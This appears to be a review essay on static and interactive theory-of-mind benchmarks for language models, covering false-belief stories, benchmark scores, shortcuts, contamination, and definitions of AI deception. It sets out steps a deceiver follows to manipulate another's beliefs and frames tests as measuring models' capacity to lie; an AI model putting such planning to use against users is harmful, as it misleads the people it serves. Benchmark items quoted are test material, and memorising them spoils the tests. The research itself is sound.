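# Fixed-Story and Interactive Tests of Theory of Mind in Language Models

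## Reading minds in a story and changing them in a conversation

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict, explain or influence what they do. People do this all day without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an observer sees a woman rummaging in her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The observer cannot see her desire or belief, but supposing them explains the rummaging and lets the observer guess what she will do if the purse is empty.

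Psychologists began studying theory of mind after David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have one, and much of the work since has concerned children. Researchers now give similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Usually the model reads a finished story and answers a question about one of the characters. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, notes that most existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use only question-answering. Someone trying to deceive another person, by contrast, has to deal with that person's replies.

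### The Sally and Anne story

In a false-belief task, the subject predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues devised the best-known version in 1985 to compare autistic children with others. In the story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The children then say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

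The right answer is the basket. Winters and Byrd (2026), in *Investigating perspective taking and caregiver-proxy–child communication attitude agreement in early childhood stuttering*, explain that an experimenter acts out the scene with two dolls and asks plain questions, such as where the marble is now, to check that the child has followed the story. The main question works only if Sally is mistaken. If she knew that the marble had moved, a child who ignored her and simply pointed at the marble would still be right.

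Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published the first such study two years earlier. According to their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

Psychologists also sort these questions by order. A zero-order answer gives the facts, a first-order answer gives what Sally believes about them, and a second-order answer gives what Anne thinks Sally believes. In the original story Anne is right about Sally's belief, so the first- and second-order answers are the same. To make them differ, experimenters let Sally watch through the keyhole while Anne moves the marble, unaware that Sally is watching.

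| | Sally is away | Sally watches through the keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| Where the marble is | box | box |
| Where Sally believes it is (first order) | basket | box |
| Where Anne believes Sally will look (second order) | basket | basket |

In the keyhole version, Anne is the one with the false belief. Children pass first-order tasks at around four but need another one to three years to pass second-order tasks such as this, according to Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Their failures are also hard to interpret. A child who says that Anne expects Sally to look in the box may be reporting where the marble is or where Sally thinks it is. Arslan and colleagues used a story in which a third person later moves the object again, to a place neither character knows about, so that the two mistakes lead to different answers.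 Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65% matched the first-order belief and 29% the real location.

Deceiving Sally is riskier for Anne in the keyhole version. If Anne told her that the marble was still in the basket, Sally would know at once that Anne was lying.

### The same scene as a live exchange

Suppose Anne wants to keep the marble. The basket is deep and full of other toys, so Sally can search for a while without concluding that the marble is gone. As she searches, she asks Anne whether she has seen it, whether anybody came in, and what is rattling in the box.

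Whether Anne deceives Sally here depends a little on the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. But Sally already had her false belief before Anne spoke. Thomas Carson's broader definition covers her case because it also counts causing someone to persist in a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan require that the person would have given up the belief if the deceiver hadn't acted. This condition matters for measuring deception, because if Sally would have kept digging anyway, her digging is no evidence of Anne's skill. An experimenter therefore needs some idea of what Sally would have believed if Anne had said nothing, or something else.

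"Deceive" is also a success verb, meaning that it applies only when the attempt works. If Sally opens the box anyway, Anne has only tried to deceive her. Anne can deceive Sally without lying. "I saw you put it in the basket" is true, and it may keep Sally searching there longer than a false statement would. Mahon also counts questions and silence as possible means of deception, though philosophers disagree about whether merely leaving someone's mistake uncorrected is enough.

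Calling a program deceptive raises the question of whether it can intend anything. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets that question aside. It defines deception as a sender's signal leading a receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, on which the receiver sensibly acts in a way that benefits the sender or could do so. Deception is sustained when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth over many steps, to the sender's advantage. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) includes intention in its definition but infers it from behaviour. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. It intends the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose one policy over another. This definition is closer to ordinary usage,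 and an experimenter can apply it without a theory of machine minds, provided the experiment shows what the program would have done in other circumstances.

Belief manipulation, a broader term than deception, means acting to give another party, the target, a belief that serves the actor's ends. It is deception when the belief is false and the actor intends it to be. To manipulate Sally's beliefs, Anne has to do roughly the following.

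1. Find out what Sally believes and wants. Did she see anything through the keyhole? Is she after this marble, or would any toy do? Anne can ask or watch, and she must judge when she knows enough to speak.
2. Predict how each thing she might say would change Sally's mind. "I never touched your marble" answers a question Sally has not asked, and may give her the idea.
3. Choose a message and send it.
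4. Read the reply. "Are you sure?" could be idle, or it could mean that Sally has started to look at the box.
5. Revise her picture of Sally, and the plan with it.
6. Stay consistent. If Anne has said that she was out of the room too, she cannot later vouch that nobody came in.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) credits Wimmer and Perner with the early observation that a deceiver has to treat the other person's false belief as a sub-goal of a plan. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the early steps for a persuader who doesn't yet know what the target believes or wants. The persuader inquires, simulates the effect of a particular disclosure, and then intervenes. The paper uses the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to plan this way from a causal model of someone's beliefs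 and desires.

Prediction is harder than it looks because a message also carries information about its sender. Arslan and colleagues imagine a boy who has secretly eaten some chocolates his mother told him not to touch. When she returns, he says he does not like chocolate with nuts. The remark may be true, but it gives him away because he should not know that the chocolates contain nuts.

### Three ways in which tests differ

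The story and the live exchange differ in at least three respects, which are easy to run together.

One difference is the test-taker's place in the scene. Moore and colleagues call the classic tasks "spectatorial" because people predict the outcome of a situation they have no part in. Anne, by contrast, is in the room, and what Sally thinks of her affects what Sally will believe.

Fixed stories and conversations also differ in whether the other person's beliefs change. Sally's belief about the marble is settled by the time she comes back, so a model only has to infer it correctly once. In a conversation, her beliefs can change with every sentence, so the model has to keep updating its inference.

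Finally, tests differ in whether the test-taker has to answer or to act. Saying where Sally will look is different from getting her to look there, so some researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting another agent correctly) from functional theory of mind (acting well in response to that agent). *Small-scale deceit* (1989) describes an early test that required action. Researchers watched 50 children between two and a half and five play a hide-and-seek board game and looked for deceptive strategies that the children used of their own accord.

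These differences can vary separately:

| Format | Test-taker's place | The other's beliefs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sally and Anne story | observer | fixed | answer |
| A recorded negotiation, with questions about the speakers | observer | changing | answer |
| "Where will Sally look?", put to someone in the room with her | participant | fixed | answer |
| Helping an adult who is struggling to open a box | participant | fixed | action |
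| Anne talking to Sally | participant | changing | action |

The recorded negotiation differs from the story only in that beliefs change during the conversation, and questioning someone in the room differs only in where the test-taker is. In the helping task, one of several designs for children that Moore and colleagues describe, the child unlocks one of two boxes so that an adult can get a toy. Compared with questioning someone in the room, this task replaces an answer with an action. If a model passed the story test but failed with a live Sally, any of these three differences could explain the failure, and only intermediate formats could separate them.

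A static test consists of a fixed text and questions about it, and the test-taker's answers don't change what comes next. It is also called a vignette test when the text is a short story. In an interactive test, the test-taker's words or actions change what the other party does. The test-taker is usually an observer answering questions about fixed beliefs in a static test, while in the fullest kind of interactive test they are a participant acting on beliefs that change. Formats between these two need to be classified carefully. A recorded negotiation is a static test, despite the interaction it contains, because the test-taker has no part in it. The helping task is barely interactive because it ends after one move.

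### What a story question can sample

A story can test more understanding of deception than the question about Sally suggests. In Wimmer and Perner's continued stories, the object's owner wants either to mislead a rival about where it is or to inform a friend. He wrongly believes it is still in its old place, so he will send the friend there and the rival to the new place, where it really is. Children who had answered the original question correctly also predicted what he would say correctly 85% of the time. They had to work out which message suited his purpose, given what he believed, which is a reasonable example of the third step in Anne's list.

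An experimenter can test prediction just as easily with a story, by asking what Sally will think if Anne says that she never touched the marble. The experimenter can also test whether a model understands a reply, by printing Sally's "Are you sure?" and asking what she now suspects. A longer transcript could include an inconsistency for the test-taker to spot.

A fixed story cannot test the remaining abilities. The text supplies the facts about Sally, or clues to them, so the test-taker never has to decide what to ask her or when to stop asking. It also cannot fully test revision, because Sally never reacts to anything the test-taker says. Finally, the test-taker has made no earlier statements to stay consistent with, and spotting a slip in someone else's story is a different task from keeping one's own story straight under questioning.

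Testing the steps one at a time also hides how they combine. Someone who gets each of the six steps right 90% of the time, independently, gets all six right only about 53% of the time. But in a conversation, Anne can notice that a remark has gone wrong and smooth things over, whereas a wrong answer to a story question stays wrong. So a story score might overstate or understate what someone could do in conversation, and reasoning about the formats will not settle which.

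Interactive tests can also leave out steps. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, comes close to the reworked scene. The model plays Marie, who has two boxes in front of her, one with a treasure in it. She answers questions from another player, whom she is supposed to either help or hinder. The instructions state that the other player doesn't know which box holds the treasure, so Marie has to choose her words but doesn't have to find out what he believes at the start.

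### Predictive validity and confounds

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on a separately measured task. To estimate it, a researcher gives the same people or programs both the test and the task and computes the correlation between the two scores, a number from −1 to 1 that is near 0 when a high score on one is no guide to the other. With few test-takers, only a strong correlation can be distinguished from chance. With ten language models, for example, it has to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual 5% significance test. If every model gets nearly full marks on a story test, the test cannot rank them and so cannot predict how they will differ on the task.

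Winters and Byrd ran a small check of this kind on 111 children who stutter, aged three to six. They scored the children on first- and second-order versions of the Sally and Anne task, then measured how often child and caregiver gave matching answers to twelve questions about the child's feelings about talking. Speech scores, language scores and age helped to predict agreement, but the false-belief score did not once those were taken into account. This is a weak test of the task, since only two of the twelve questions required the child to think about other people's views, and agreement depended as much on the caregiver's insight as on the child's. But the study was right to score the ability first, then measure the outcome separately and allow for other factors that could affect both.

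Those other things are confounds, meaning anything other than the ability of interest that raises or lowers a score. Memory could be one in the false-belief task, but Wimmer and Perner found that when four- to six-year-olds got the question wrong, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases. Moore and colleagues point to a confound that raises scores. A child or a program can pass by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering what Sally believes. The story, or one very like it, may also have been in a language model's training text.

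Live conversation introduces its own confounds. Sally may be gullible, or too polite to open someone else's box. A persuader may succeed with stock arguments or many new facts that would work on almost anyone. Moore and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between internal validity (confidence that a score reflects the ability being tested) and external validity (resemblance to the situations where the ability matters).

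What counts as a confound, however, depends on what the test is meant to measure. Stock rhetoric that works on everyone spoils a test of whether a model reasons about beliefs, because the model can persuade people without doing so. A test of whether the model can change a real person's mind should count success with that rhetoric.

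## Tests built on fixed stories and recorded conversations

### How a story test works

Most story tests give the model a short text, a question and a few possible answers, one of which is correct. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Random guessing scores about 50% with two options and 25% with four, so a score of 60% can be poor or respectable depending on the format.

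In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's best models, a version of the Sally and Anne story with a cat in it. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John then comes home, not knowing what has happened. A tester could ask several things about this story:

| Question | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
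| Where is the cat? | box | Mark moved it |
| Where does John think the cat is? | basket | John put it there and missed the move |
| Where does Mark think John will look? | basket | Mark knows that John was away |
| Where does John think Mark will look? | basket | John knows of only one place, and Mark saw him use it |

The question about the cat's real location is a control question that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. If a model gets it wrong, it hasn't followed the story, and its other answers are hard to interpret. The question about John's belief is first-order, and the questions about what one man thinks the other will do are second-order.

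Of those second-order questions, the one about where Mark thinks John will look is harder, because the reader has to separate what Mark knows from what Mark knows John saw. Working out where John thinks Mark will look doesn't require this, because John knows of only one thing that has happened to the cat, and both men were there for it. A model could also answer every belief question correctly by always naming the cat's first location.

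Kosinski had the model continue the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the" without giving it answer options, and measured the probability of each possible next word. Ullman (2023) reports in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

### Scores from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026

Researchers were turning false-belief stories into question sets for computers by 2017, according to *MuSeToM* (2026). ToMi, which is still in use, dates from 2019. Its makers wrote it after finding regularities in the earlier sets that a program could exploit, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Kosinski then concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds, and researchers have disputed that claim in much of the later work.

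Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions from scratch for *ToMBench*, covering hints, white lies, faux pas and persuasion as well as false beliefs. The best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3% against 85.4% for 20 graduate students, though it beat the students on the false-belief stories. Under a stricter rule, under which one wrong answer failed the whole story, the students' score fell by 13.6 points and every model's by at least 20, so the models had answered some questions correctly without fully understanding the story.

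By the end of that year, Sclar, Yu and colleagues had built ExploreToM (*Explore Theory-of-Mind*, 2024), a test made by generating stories with a program and keeping the ones that models got wrong. On the hardest batches, GPT-4o scored 9% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%.

In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks. Surprisingly, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%, slightly above the 70.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. On the ToMBench questions, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% and Luna 73.8%. Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had reported a ToMBench score below 60% for the same version of GPT-3.5. Chung and colleagues used only 730 of the 2,860 ToMBench questions and wrote their own prompts, which may explain the difference, but a gap of more than 15 points for the same model is a good reason not to compare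 scores across studies. And if nine benchmarks together can't distinguish models released three years apart, they probably can't do much to predict which of those models would be better at lying.

Stronger models do well on simple questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of its first-order questions correctly without being prompted to reason. On Hi-ToM, a 2023 set with questions up to the fourth order, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached about 80% when told to reason step by step. Three criticisms of story tests affect how much these scores mean: that small changes to a story make models fail, that the stories contain shortcuts, and that models have seen the answers before.

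### Small changes to the story

Ullman altered details in Kosinski's stories that should change the answer. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

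GPT-3.5 failed on altered versions of the cat story in the same way. When a glass chest and a clear plastic box replaced the basket and the original box, the model answered that John believed the cat was in the chest. When Mark phoned John to tell him about the move, and John believed him, the model still gave 97% to the basket. In the most telling version, both men come home and the question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself. The model gave 99% to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket. That answer makes little sense as reasoning about Mark, but it is what one would expect from a model that has learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

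Ullman picked these few examples by hand, and only one model was shown to fail them. The model might have scored much better on average over many stories, but Ullman argues that averaging would be a mistake, because a single failure can matter more than many successes when the question is how the successes came about. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned the method. Ullman also accepts that the errors might come from a poor grasp of scenes or of words like "in" and "on", rather than from anything to do with minds.

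An earlier version of the paper reported one more failure than the final version because the prompt accidentally had two spaces before a sentence instead of one. The extra space switched GPT-3.5's preferred word from "popcorn" to "chocolate". This sensitivity counts against the model and also weakens any conclusion that rests on a single prompt.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so they wrote a new one for each of his principles. The reasoning models held up better against changes of this kind. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have developed a new kind of reasoning about minds. The distinction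 may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the model will be right about John. Ullman's specific complaint was fair about GPT-3.5 but is weaker now.

### Shortcuts in the wording

A story's narration can give away the answer to a test question. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a narrator who mentions that Carlos didn't see the apple move and so doesn't know where it is. A model that reads this sentence doesn't have to infer what Carlos knows. Narrators condense events, and when they choose what to mention, they tend to leave hints that a real scene would not contain.

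The structure of the questions can allow a subtler shortcut. You et al. set out to measure how many separate pieces of evidence a nested question requires. Their method breaks the question into a chain of beliefs and finds the latest event that settles each one. For "Where does Mark think John will look?", the chain is Mark's own belief, then Mark's belief about John's. Mark's moving the cat settles the first, and John's putting it in the basket settles the second. These are two different events, so the question's effective order is 2. In general, the effective order of a question that names *k* people is the number of different events that settle its parts, which can be anything from 1 to *k*. "Where does John think Mark will look?" also names two people, but its effective order is 1 because John's putting the cat in the basket settles both parts.

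You and colleagues then checked the hardest published questions in three benchmarks. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions had an effective order of 2, as did only 6.6% of the second-order location questions they examined from ExploreToM. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of 4. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location, so a model could often be right while ignoring most of the nesting.

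They also wrote a test of their own, HOPToM, by fixing who knows what before writing each story, so that every layer of every main question needs its own event. Accuracy without any prompting to reason was as follows, in per cent:

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
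| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Some of this weakness comes from answering without reasoning first. With step-by-step prompting, the four models averaged 90.3% at first order and 62.0% at second order on the half of the test written as prose. With extended thinking, they averaged about 60% at fourth order. People also found the fourth-order questions hard. Participants in a small pilot with three stories got 6.7% of them right, but unlike the models, they had to answer without rereading the story.

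Someone lying to one person needs some idea of what that person thinks the liar knows, so second-order beliefs matter a good deal, while fourth-order beliefs probably matter little. The second column is therefore the main concern, and even models that reason step by step miss more than a third of the questions there.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence for shortcuts. Small models trained on such tests reached high accuracy while their written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. This evidence is weaker than the audit's because the models may have been tracking beliefs without writing the steps down, but it shows that models can score well without any visible reasoning about minds.

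### Test items in the training data

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, where published tests are also available. *XToM* (2025) argues that most existing benchmarks were published before the models now tested on them were trained, so the questions were probably in the training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* raises the same concern about GPT-4's strong results on a collection of older psychological tasks. It adds that GPT-4 passed the original second-order Sally and Anne story but did not always pass reworded versions.

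The dates show only that a model could have memorised the answers, but there is better evidence that models do so when they can. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that models memorised and exploited test questions that researchers had deliberately mixed into their training text. Enough further training on fresh text could weaken or even reverse this effect. For any particular theory-of-mind benchmark, then, contamination is likely but its size is unknown.

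Contamination can help a model even if it doesn't remember a particular question. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 outperformed the students in their study on false beliefs because it had learned the template that published stories follow, in which one person moves something without another's knowledge. Their own stories were new in 2024, but they planned to release them publicly, so the protection against contamination would be temporary.

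### Generating new stories

One response is to generate new stories on demand. In ExploreToM, a story begins as a sequence of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something. Sclar and colleagues wrote code that records how each type of action changes the world and each character's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is out of the room, the program records that the apple is salted, that Beth knows this and that Anne doesn't. It can then compute the answer to "Does Anne think that Charles knows the apple is salted?" from these records, without a language model. It also handles characters who watch in secret, say on a security camera, and characters who are present but looking at a phone.

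Random stories are mostly useless for this purpose. When Sclar and colleagues generated them from the actions that ToMi uses, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. They also wanted stories that would be hard for a particular model, so they used A\* search, which builds stories a few actions at a time. It gives each partial story *s* a score, *f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*), where *g*(*s*) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far and *h*(*s*) is a small penalty for stories that look unlikely to end up with the features the researcher asked for, such as three characters. The search favours partial stories with the lowest scores, which are mostly those the model already answers questions about incorrectly.

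The scores of 9% and 0% come from the hardest combinations of actions, in stories that the search chose because the model had failed on them. GPT-4o got 61% right on a broader sample of questions about stories selected to be difficult for it. Human judgments on 100 questions matched the program's answers 99% of the time, so incorrect labels don't explain the failures.

But poor reasoning about beliefs may not explain them either. GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of the questions whose answer depended on which character's mind was being asked about, but only 37% of those where every character would have given the same answer. Much of the difficulty seems to have been keeping track of where people and objects were. This is a serious confound in a test of theory of mind, and we know about it only because the test included the second kind of question as a control.

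### The case for static tests

Control questions are the best way to check for shortcuts. HOPToM includes questions that name as many people as the main ones but can be answered with shallower reasoning. At fourth order, the human participants got 41.7% of the controls right, against 6.7% of the main questions. Without the controls, readers might have mistaken a middling score for a modest ability to follow four layers of belief.

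Control questions test how well a model follows the plot, so including them in a leaderboard also affects how models rank. In Chung and colleagues' study, Jev, a program that picks from a list of options instead of writing text, scored highest overall with 73.2%. When they removed the benchmarks' own control questions, Jev fell to 69.1%, behind GPT-3.5 at 70.9%.

A fixed text lets an experimenter change one thing at a time while keeping a character's beliefs constant, which would be very hard to do with a live partner's beliefs. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a woman puts an object in a blue container, one of four, and leaves. Somebody then moves the object. The model must give the probability that she looks first in each container. Some versions state which container now holds the object, and another states only that it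 has moved. The woman's belief is the same in every version, so if the model's prediction changes, its own knowledge has affected its estimate of what she believes.

Fixed stories can also help locate the error inside a model. You and colleagues took two models whose internals they could inspect and blocked their access to one paragraph of a story at a time. When a model answered correctly, the paragraph that settled the full question mattered most. When it gave the answer to a shallower question, the paragraph for that question mattered most in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. So the models had picked out evidence for the wrong person's perspective rather than guessing.

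With a static test, a researcher can also put the same thousands of questions to a dozen models, and someone else can repeat the exercise years later. I think this is the strongest practical argument for static tests, since live conversations are slower to run and turn out differently each time.

The other claimed advantage, a known right answer, is real but somewhat overstated. Hi-ToM presents each of its 600 questions in two formats, and You and colleagues found 138 questions whose official answer differed between the two. Richer stories can also have more than one plausible answer. In a ToMBench item, Mike wins a piano competition and feels guilty, and the model has to choose why. One option is that his brother works without a break to pay for his lessons, and another is that Mike made a serious mistake while playing and fears that someone will find out. Both seem like decent reasons for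 guilt. On ToMBench's persuasion stories, which come closest to manipulation, the graduate students scored only 70%, their lowest result on any of the eight tasks. The stories with the clearest answers are about where objects are, which is furthest from what a persuader has to judge.

*EnactToM* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that text benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind and that models eventually reach the top of any fixed test. Chen and colleagues largely concede the first point. They describe ToMBench as a test of understanding, and treat applying that understanding as a later step that needs its own tests. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), for example, has models plan actions that will give someone a particular belief. On this view, a static test measures one component of theory of mind and should be judged as such.

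### A chat that people leave and rejoin

FANToM, the benchmark from Kim and colleagues, uses transcripts of conversations instead of narrated stories. It has 256 conversations among several people about everyday topics such as pets. Someone leaves partway through and returns without having heard what the others said in the meantime. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The model reads everything, including the part that Kailey missed, and then answers questions about who knows what.

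There are three kinds of question, each in two formats:

| Kind of question | Example | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | the model's own words; a choice of two answers |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | a list of names; yes or no for each person |
| Information access | Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | a list of names; yes or no for each person |

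An information-access question states the breed, whereas an answerability question requires the model to find it in the chat before working out who heard it. All six versions depend on the same fact, that Kailey was out of the room, so Kim and colleagues regard a model that gets only some of them right as having "illusory" theory of mind. Their strict score, called "All", gives credit only if the model is right on every version except the belief question it answers in its own words, and a list with one name missing counts as wrong.

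GPT-4, the best 2023 model, scored 12.3% under this rule, against 87.5% for people. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model on part of the data. It outscored people on individual kinds of question, and those scores alone would have made the problem look solved, but it remained well behind people on consistency.

A 2026 rerun tested newer models on a sample of 174 of the 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the strict measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The rerun also used another language model to grade the answers, instead of the original string matching and sentence-similarity measures. Fairer grading could therefore explain some of the rise from 12.3%, though probably not most of it.

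The remaining gap of 20 points may be smaller than it looks. The human score of 87.5% comes from students who attempted only 32 question sets and got 28 right. The students also answered only three questions per set, while models had to get the yes-or-no versions right as well. Kim and colleagues thought those versions were redundant for people who had already listed the names.

In the rerun, the models sometimes overestimated what characters knew and sometimes underestimated it. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins the chat afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about the trip. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake elsewhere, treating a character as unaware of something said in front of him unless he had explicitly acknowledged it. Models did better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone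 who knew something, whereas people scored about the same on both.

A few of the answers marked wrong are arguably correct. In one chat, Elena hears about Collin's New Year tradition and leaves. Nina then arrives, announcing that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there. A model answered that he thinks she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. This answer scored zero, although it reasons well about what Collin believes.

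### What someone used to believe

The difficulty in FANToM comes mostly from tracking who was in the room. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) looks instead at what happens when one person changes their mind. Two copies of a language model played out scripted situations, each writing a private thought before every remark, and one of them revised a belief at a planned moment. In one example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day booking is possible, until Ben, the manager, explains that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Six other models then read the conversations and answered multiple-choice questions with four options.

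The models were right about what the character believed after the change 63.9% of the time on average, but right about what the character had believed before it only 27.7% of the time, barely above guessing. Their accuracy on when the change had happened was 67.5%, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

The weakest result was Llama-3.1-8B's 12.1% on the earlier beliefs, about half of what it would have got by choosing at random. To do that badly, a model must tend to choose a particular wrong answer. In the restaurant example, the options include the belief Alex ends up with, and the natural explanation is that the model chooses the newer belief over the older one. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency effects in human memory, though they didn't test any people on these questions.

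The strongest current models may not have the same problem. The six in the study were older or smaller, and the best of them, Llama-3.3-70B, got 40.9% on earlier beliefs. The study also didn't tell them to reason step by step, an instruction that helped a lot on HOPToM. The conversations are artificial, and the speakers signal their changes of mind with phrases such as "Actually" and "I just realized", which may have made the changes easier to spot than in ordinary talk.

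If the weakness persists, it would matter for deception, because Anne can only tell whether a remark has misled Sally by comparing what Sally believes now with what Sally believed a minute ago.

### Reading a conversation from outside

Conversation tests come closer to live deception than the cat story does. Kim and colleagues present theirs as a test of theory of mind "in interactions", but the characters interact only with each other. Alex learns about the 24-hour rule at the same point in the transcript whatever the model answers. Stopping the transcript after every line to ask a new question wouldn't let the model affect the conversation, because the next line is already written.

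The model is also given more of the conversation than any participant would hear. Its input includes what Linda said while Kailey was out, which it must exclude when describing what Kailey knows. If the model were in the chat as Kailey's friend, it might have missed part of the conversation too.

If the model's goal were to make Kailey believe that Linda had bought a poodle, the transcript would be of little use in choosing what to say. It records how people responded to what was actually said, not how Kailey would have responded to a different remark.

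## Tests that ask the model to act on what it infers

### Predicting a partner and responding to it

A model that can say what Kailey missed may still say the wrong thing to her. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they never test for this failure. They measure a model's ability to predict behaviour separately from its ability to use the prediction when deciding what to do, because they think it is unsafe to assume that the two go together in language models, as we usually assume they do in people.

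They score literal theory of mind, how well the model predicts the other agent, by the distance between its predictions and what the agent does. In their experiments, this is the percentage of wrong predictions. They score functional theory of mind, how well the model acts, by regret, the reward lost compared with the best response to the partner. If *r* is the model's reward in a round and *b* is what the best response would have earned, regret is the sum of *b* − *r* over all the rounds.

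One of their games, the Battle of the Sexes, shows how the measures come apart. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but the model prefers the cinema and its partner prefers the theatre. If both go to the cinema, the model gets 10 points and the partner 7. At the theatre it is the other way round, and if they miss each other neither gets anything. Suppose the partner goes to the theatre every night:

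| Night | Model's prediction | Model's choice | Points | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cinema | cinema | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | theatre | cinema | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | theatre | theatre | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | theatre | cinema | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | theatre | theatre | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The model predicts its partner correctly on four nights out of five, but its regret is 21 points, or 4.2 a night. If it had always gone where it predicted its partner would be, it would have lost only the 7 points from the first night. It lost the other 14 on nights when it predicted its partner's location correctly but went to the cinema anyway.

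Riemer and colleagues ran games like this for 100 rounds against partners that only ever made one move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, with a point for a win and a point off for a loss, random play against such a partner costs 1 point a round on average. They compared language models with a simple learning program that keeps a table of what has happened so far:

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
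|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 could predict its opponent's moves but still did little better than chance. A player who acted on those predictions would have won every round. Game theory can justify random play because no opponent can exploit it, but this opponent wasn't trying to exploit anything.

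The literal scores are also somewhat suspect, because the researchers got predictions by having the model complete a sentence saying which option the other player chose. After dozens of identical rounds, a model can do that by continuing the pattern. When they asked Mixtral an ordinary question instead, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, even though the partner never changed its move. Its play also got worse, but the difference between its actual regret and the regret from following its predictions nearly halved. Some of the gap between predicting and acting therefore came from prompting the model differently for each.

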